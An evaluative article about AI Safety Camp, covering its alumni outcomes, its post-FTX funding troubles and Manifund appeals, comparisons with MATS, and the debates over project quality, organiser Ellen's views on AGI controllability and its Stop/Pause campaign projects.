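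The other assessment was a survey in which 99 people rated books, courses, podcasts and other resources on AI alignment. The camp had the highest average rating for usefulness, 3.4 out of 4, and 3.7 among people paid to do technical alignment research. But respondents rated only what they had used, and the survey's totals (average rating multiplied by number of users) imply that at most 25 of the 99 rated the camp, including at most five of the paid researchers. People who had left the field after a camp were also unlikely to be reading the forums where they might see the survey.

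### Jobs and organisations

In the funding case for the eleventh edition, the organisers reported that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. The list behind these numbers has 29 jobs, one contract, seven internships, four scholarships and at least 16 founders, so the 43 must include some positions that aren't ordinary jobs. The list covers only positions the organisers know about, so the true number is probably higher.

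A count like this can't show what the camp caused. Rai Pokorny, for example, was a software engineer at Google before the camp and later joined OpenAI's team for aligning highly capable AI, but Arb thought the camp had probably played only a small part in that career. Similarly, ten organisations have alumni among their founders, but AI Safety Camp names only three that came out of conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and the AI Standards Lab.

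The organisers don't regard all the jobs as good results. They consider positions at OpenAI net negative and have serious concerns about those at other companies trying to build AGI. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* reports that projects from the 2025 edition led to published papers, further grants and full-time work in AI safety, but it gives no totals to compare with the edition's 187 participants and research leads.

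## Why does the camp keep asking for money, and should funders give it?

AI Safety Camp keeps asking for money because it has had no large, regular funder since FTX collapsed in 2022. The organisers raise money for one edition at a time, and whether the next one goes ahead usually depends on one or two big gifts. Critics have mostly objected to the projects or to Ellen's views, and hardly anyone has called the camp too expensive. The case for paying the organisers is fairly strong, but the case for stipends is weaker, as Linsefors largely accepts.

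### How the money ran out

By July 2022 the camp had received $600,000 in grants. According to the EA Forum, $290,000 came from the Future Fund, which gave away FTX money; $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the LTFF; and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). FTX's bankruptcy exposed the camp to clawback claims, which are demands to return money to repay FTX's creditors. The organisers froze $255,000 to cover such claims. In June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

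In December 2023, AI Safety Camp published a funding case for its tenth edition with two main budgets. The cheaper one was $58,000, covering $2,000 for software and $7,000 a month for each of two organisers over four months. The organisers would start the projects and then leave the teams to themselves. The normal budget was $313,000, which would pay three organisers for six months and included $185,000 for stipends.

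A month later, donors had offered only $7,000 on Manifund, which would return the money unless the total reached $28,000. The organisers then warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had no savings left to run another edition unpaid. The $28,000 would have paid two organisers for about two months. Linsefors said she would probably quit if they got nothing more.

The appeal worked, although Manifund had to extend the deadline by two weeks. The transactions on Ellen's Manifund page show $48,257 in the first round, including two gifts of $15,000, and about $68,500 in total. Later in 2024, the organisers found enough money for back pay and the tenth edition's salaries, but Ellen did not say where. The edition ran as planned and cost $189,000, of which $110,000 went to three organisers and $76,000 to stipends. The Manifund donations would have covered little more than a third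 of the total cost.

### The appeals for 2026 and 2027

In January 2025 Ellen advertised the next funding case on the forums under the title *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. This time the organisers set out four funding levels. With $15,000 they would support ten projects without running a full camp. With $40,000, plus $21,000 left over from earlier camps, Ellen and Kralisch would run the eleventh edition for $30,500 each. Adding a third organiser would bring the total to $70,000, and adding stipends would bring it to $300,000.

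John Salter, a commenter on the EA Forum, suspected that stipends made up more than 80% of the costs and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they were 76% of the full budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of the value. She called them the least cost-effective part of the camp, which was why they had the lowest priority, but she thought stipends for participants from low-income countries were probably worth the money.

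Donors gave about $45,200, of which $32,000 came from two of them. The eleventh edition went ahead in 2026 with 27 projects, two more than the organisers had promised if they raised $40,000. Grants had been scarce in the year before the appeal. Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the Manifund version of the appeal, reports $30,000 from individual SFF grantors in that year but no main SFF grant. The camp received two pieces of feedback from SFF, one very enthusiastic and the other explaining that about 100 projects were competing for its money.

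SFF then offered to match donations of up to $110,000. AI Safety Camp explained in its appeal that SFF would otherwise keep the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. Each dollar donated brought the camp two, but the second therefore came partly at the expense of whatever else SFF would have funded. The drive raised $20,000 before the eleventh edition began.

The appeal for the twelfth edition, due in 2027, used the rest of the match. AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover salaries and project expenses, or up to $180,000 if donors also wanted to pay for longer-term planning and another organiser. In late January 2026, it had raised nothing on Manifund, where the minimum was $20,000. One donor then gave $40,000, and four smaller gifts added $290. By March, according to the version Linsefors posted on the EA Forum, the remaining match had fallen from $90,000 to $50,000, so SFF had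 apparently agreed to match the large gift. With the match, the camp would have about $80,000, which is less than the organisers asked for but more than the $61,000 they had budgeted for two salaries the year before.

| Edition | Budgets in the appeal | Raised on Manifund | Did it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2025) | $28,000 minimum, $58,000 or $313,000 | $68,500 | Yes |
| 11 (2026) | $15,000, $40,000, $70,000 or $300,000 | $45,200 | Yes |
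| 12 (2027) | $126,000 or $180,000 | $40,300 before matching | Unclear |

It is unclear whether there will be a 2027 edition. No call for project leads seems to have appeared by late November 2026, when the project list would normally be out. Ellen's Manifund profile still described the program as active and listed no newer appeal. EA Funds has announced that it is closing the LTFF and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and will also support field-building. The camp could apply there, and people who have not judged it before might review the application.

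### Does MATS make the camp unnecessary?

Thomas Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing the camp. One possible reason was competition from MATS, which had steadily improved and become more prestigious, and from residencies at OpenAI or Anthropic, which some people could go straight into. Kwa concluded that the camp was unlikely to attract the best people and might be a poor use of mentors' time.

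Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but said this was by design. She argued that after MATS has taken the strongest applicants and mentors, there are still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. A funder who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running would have to believe that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She doubted the first and found the second absurd. Some of the camp's participants had gone on to MATS, which suggests that MATS's selection does miss people, at least early on. The camp is also open to people who can't leave a job or degree for a full-time program.

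She also thought the point about mentors was mistaken, since the camp hardly uses any. Its leads are often little-known people who give their time in exchange for help with their own projects. She thought planning and leading a project was easier than mentoring someone, and that the leads made up for some of their inexperience by working alongside the team. Kwa later acknowledged that she might be right about why lower average talent was acceptable.

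This is a good answer to the claim that the camp is redundant, but it doesn't show that the people MATS misses gain enough to justify the cost. That depends heavily on how much the camp costs. One participant from the 2022 edition thought the camp had less impact than MATS and that its projects were worse, but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. If that ratio holds per participant, the camp needs only a fiftieth of MATS's effect per person to be equally good value.

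The participant guessed at the ratio without researching it. But the camp is cheap. The tenth edition cost about $1,000 for each participant and lead, including stipends, partly because the organisers accept low pay. Each organiser's $30,500 salary for the eleventh edition would cover a little over four months at the $7,000 a month they used in their first budget. A funder who wanted the camp to last would probably have to pay more than recent donors have.

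### Were the later projects good enough?

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the LTFF, gave the most specific reasons for not funding it. He looked at the leads and teams for an upcoming edition, probably the one in 2023, and was unexcited by almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against any grant. He still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps. But the leads seemed to him much weaker than in past years, and the new format depended more on them, so he didn't think the early record was a good guide to what a new grant would achieve.

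That reasoning is sound, since a grant pays for the next edition and not the previous ones, but it depends on Habryka's ability to tell from a plan which projects will do well. The 2023 edition included the team that became the AI Standards Lab, the camp's best-funded project. Habryka may have counted it among the few he liked, but one success of that size could justify a cheap camp even if most of its projects achieve little.

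Bushnaq, the Apollo researcher who credits the camp with his career, had a better impression of the leads. He had looked only briefly at the 2024 projects, but they seemed no worse on average than those in his own edition. This surprised him because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. He thought the new format might let the camp grow far beyond the size MATS could manage.

Linsefors defended the range of projects. She had changed her mind about AI safety many times and was uncertain which approach was right, so she believed in trying everything that had a reasonable plan and was unlikely to do harm. She argued that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people won't find it if someone at the top decides what they may explore. She expected any reader to dislike most of the projects on the list, but different readers to dislike different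 ones. She also noted that Habryka was one person, and that his refusal coincided with a large drop in funding for the whole field.

She replied to the worry that weak projects waste people's time by saying that participants are adults and that the plans tell them enough to decide whether to join. She knew of one person in the previous edition who regretted taking part because they could have learned more elsewhere. She also thought many people would learn more on a mediocre project than on their own.

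Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project on using AI to give wise advice, was very grateful to the camp but thought this expected too much of newcomers, who are badly placed to judge which projects are promising. Leong argued that if the camp insisted on a strong theory of how each project would help, participants would also learn to think about impact. Linsefors pointed to the camp's existing requirement, but under that rule the theory only has to make sense, not be strong.

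### Ellen's views on AGI

Ellen believes that nobody can keep AGI safe in the long run. His argument draws heavily on the work of Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer. He argues that an AGI would have a vast number of components that interact with each other and with their surroundings. As the number of components grows, the possible effects of these interactions grow faster than any control system's ability to detect, predict and correct them. Effects that help the components survive and spread would then accumulate, as useful traits do in evolution, and some would be lethal to people. By Ellen's account, Bushnaq objected that a sufficiently powerful AI could control any effect that evolution might act on. Ellen considers this unsound because he thinks there would be too many effects for any system to control.

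Kwa was about 90% sure that Landry's writing was crankery. He cited Paul Christiano, who had written that the scientific community would probably see it that way, and a post by Ellen that LessWrong users had voted down to −46. Kwa said he was not attacking Ellen's character, but he doubted that someone who could not tell such work from good research should be selecting projects. He admitted that he had not studied Landry's argument, because it was hard to read and he thought it unlikely to be worth the effort.

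Ellen replied that votes and reputations were a poor way to judge a technical argument. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who works with him, had spent six hours discussing it with Landry, and SFF had given the work $170,000. Ellen argued that even a 5% chance of the argument being right would matter, because if it was right, much alignment research was bound to fail. But he acknowledged that he should not have shared some of the posts, since they were not polished enough and guided readers poorly through the reasoning.

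Whether the argument makes the camp worse matters more to a donor than whether it is right. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible, and she accepted most of the 2024 projects herself. In a later discussion, she said she would not have rejected any project that Ellen accepted. Bushnaq did not find Landry's argument convincing at all, but thought the 2022 edition was fantastic even though Ellen was already posting about such things then.

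During the fundraiser for the eleventh edition, a LessWrong commenter called stopping AI a reasonable aim but gave Ellen's judgement as the main reason for not supporting the camp, and would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap personally. The camp's closure seemed "marginally good" to the commenter, who hoped someone else would start something similar. People replying called the commenter Oliver, so this was presumably Habryka again, and the same person probably made the two best-known objections to the camp.

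The commenter had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated to join because of Ellen, and thought, without great confidence, that recent editions had a negative record. Bushnaq took this seriously and asked for details, but had heard nothing like it himself. The tenth edition received 405 applications, which the organisers counted as a 65% increase, so Ellen's reputation can't be keeping most people away. It might still deter some of the strongest applicants, which the total would not show.

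Open Philanthropy has also declined to fund the camp. Ellen said that its programs didn't match what the camp does, and that the organisers had sent it only a brief application in early 2023, to replace the FTX money. He and Linsefors were unwilling to choose research topics to suit a funder. He also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. A former participant suggested on the EA Forum that Ellen's public positions made a grant politically impossible. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp disagreed, saying that the organisers' part in Stop AI protests had not been a factor and that the team would be unlikely to give such involvement much weight. The team head didn't give the reasons for declining.

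### Should donors have to pay for campaigns?

Some donors like the research but don't want to pay for projects to stop or pause AI. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 to the eleventh edition but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the polarisation such campaigns cause and thought getting AGI sooner might be good. Ellen answered that the Stop/Pause projects were only a small minority of the camp's projects. He also argued that slowing AI development gives alignment researchers more time, so they needn't see the campaigners as opponents. Linsefors supports all the Stop/Pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the website, but unlike Ellen, she also thinks technical alignment is worth attempting.

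Ellen has his own doubts about the technical projects. He fears that alumni will promote shallow safety methods that help companies make dangerous systems look safe. Some alumni went to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he volunteered this as a reason not to donate.

The obvious remedy is to let donors choose what they pay for. The organisers resisted this at first because they thought it would create rivalry between the streams. More than half of their work is also general organisation, and Ellen did not want one organiser to earn less than another because of the projects he looked after. By late 2025 they were accepting earmarked gifts of at least $5,000. Two donors gave $15,000 of the $20,000 raised in that drive, all of it for Stop/Pause projects. The campaigns may put off some donors, but they also bring in money that the camp might not otherwise get.

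Earmarking doesn't help people who object to the association itself. The former participant on the EA Forum pointed out that a government employee might not want to lead a project for an organisation that also hosts protest groups. Meeting this objection would require splitting the camp in two, which the organisers have not done. One of them doubted that pretending to be two programs would help, and suggested that donors worried about their reputation could give anonymously, as some already had.

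### What supporters say

Bushnaq made a second donation, of $5,500, for the eleventh edition. He thought it was "insane" that the camp could not get funding, since four of the six people on his team at Apollo had attended one. Other alumni described smaller, more typical benefits. Marcel Mir joined a 2024 project on copyright and training data straight after a master's degree in law, and was later due to start work at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Tristan Williams, who led a project the same year, doubted that SPAR, another part-time research program, would have accepted someone with so little experience. Two of his team members moved into AI safety, though he didn't know whether they would have done so anyway.

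The organisers' appeals since late 2024 have quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI. He called the camp the "gold standard" for this type of program and said that if he were going to back a talent funnel, he would start there. His praise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was reporting what everyone else told him. Chen also said he relied mostly on what he had read online.

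Many of the doubts are second-hand too. Chen couldn't understand why other donors weren't more enthusiastic, and wondered whether the camp had got worse or was bad at fundraising. Another donor, Jason, shared his confusion and offered $500 on the condition that others gave about 30 times as much. The former participant warned that people might be holding back only because others were. A grantmaker who had made "a different call" on the camp agreed that failing to get funding is weak evidence about a project, because the field has so few funders.

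### Have the appeals themselves put donors off?

One EA Forum commenter wrote that the organisers could announce the last AI Safety Camp only so many times before donors wanted to see changes that would make it financially viable. The commenter added that a $300,000 target made small gifts seem pointless, because people would overlook the $15,000 minimum. An organiser replied that the camp had survived every year by running the program they thought was best, and wanted more evidence that restructuring would help before trying it.

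The complaint about the target seems reasonable, since more than three quarters of the $300,000 was for stipends that even Linsefors ranked last. The warnings are harder to fault, because the organisers really were unpaid in early 2024. The January 2024 appeal also raised more on Manifund than either of the later ones. For the twelfth edition, the organisers used a plain title, lowered the top target to $180,000 and left general stipends out of the budget. The EA Forum version had no comments by March 2026, compared with 32 on the January 2024 appeal.
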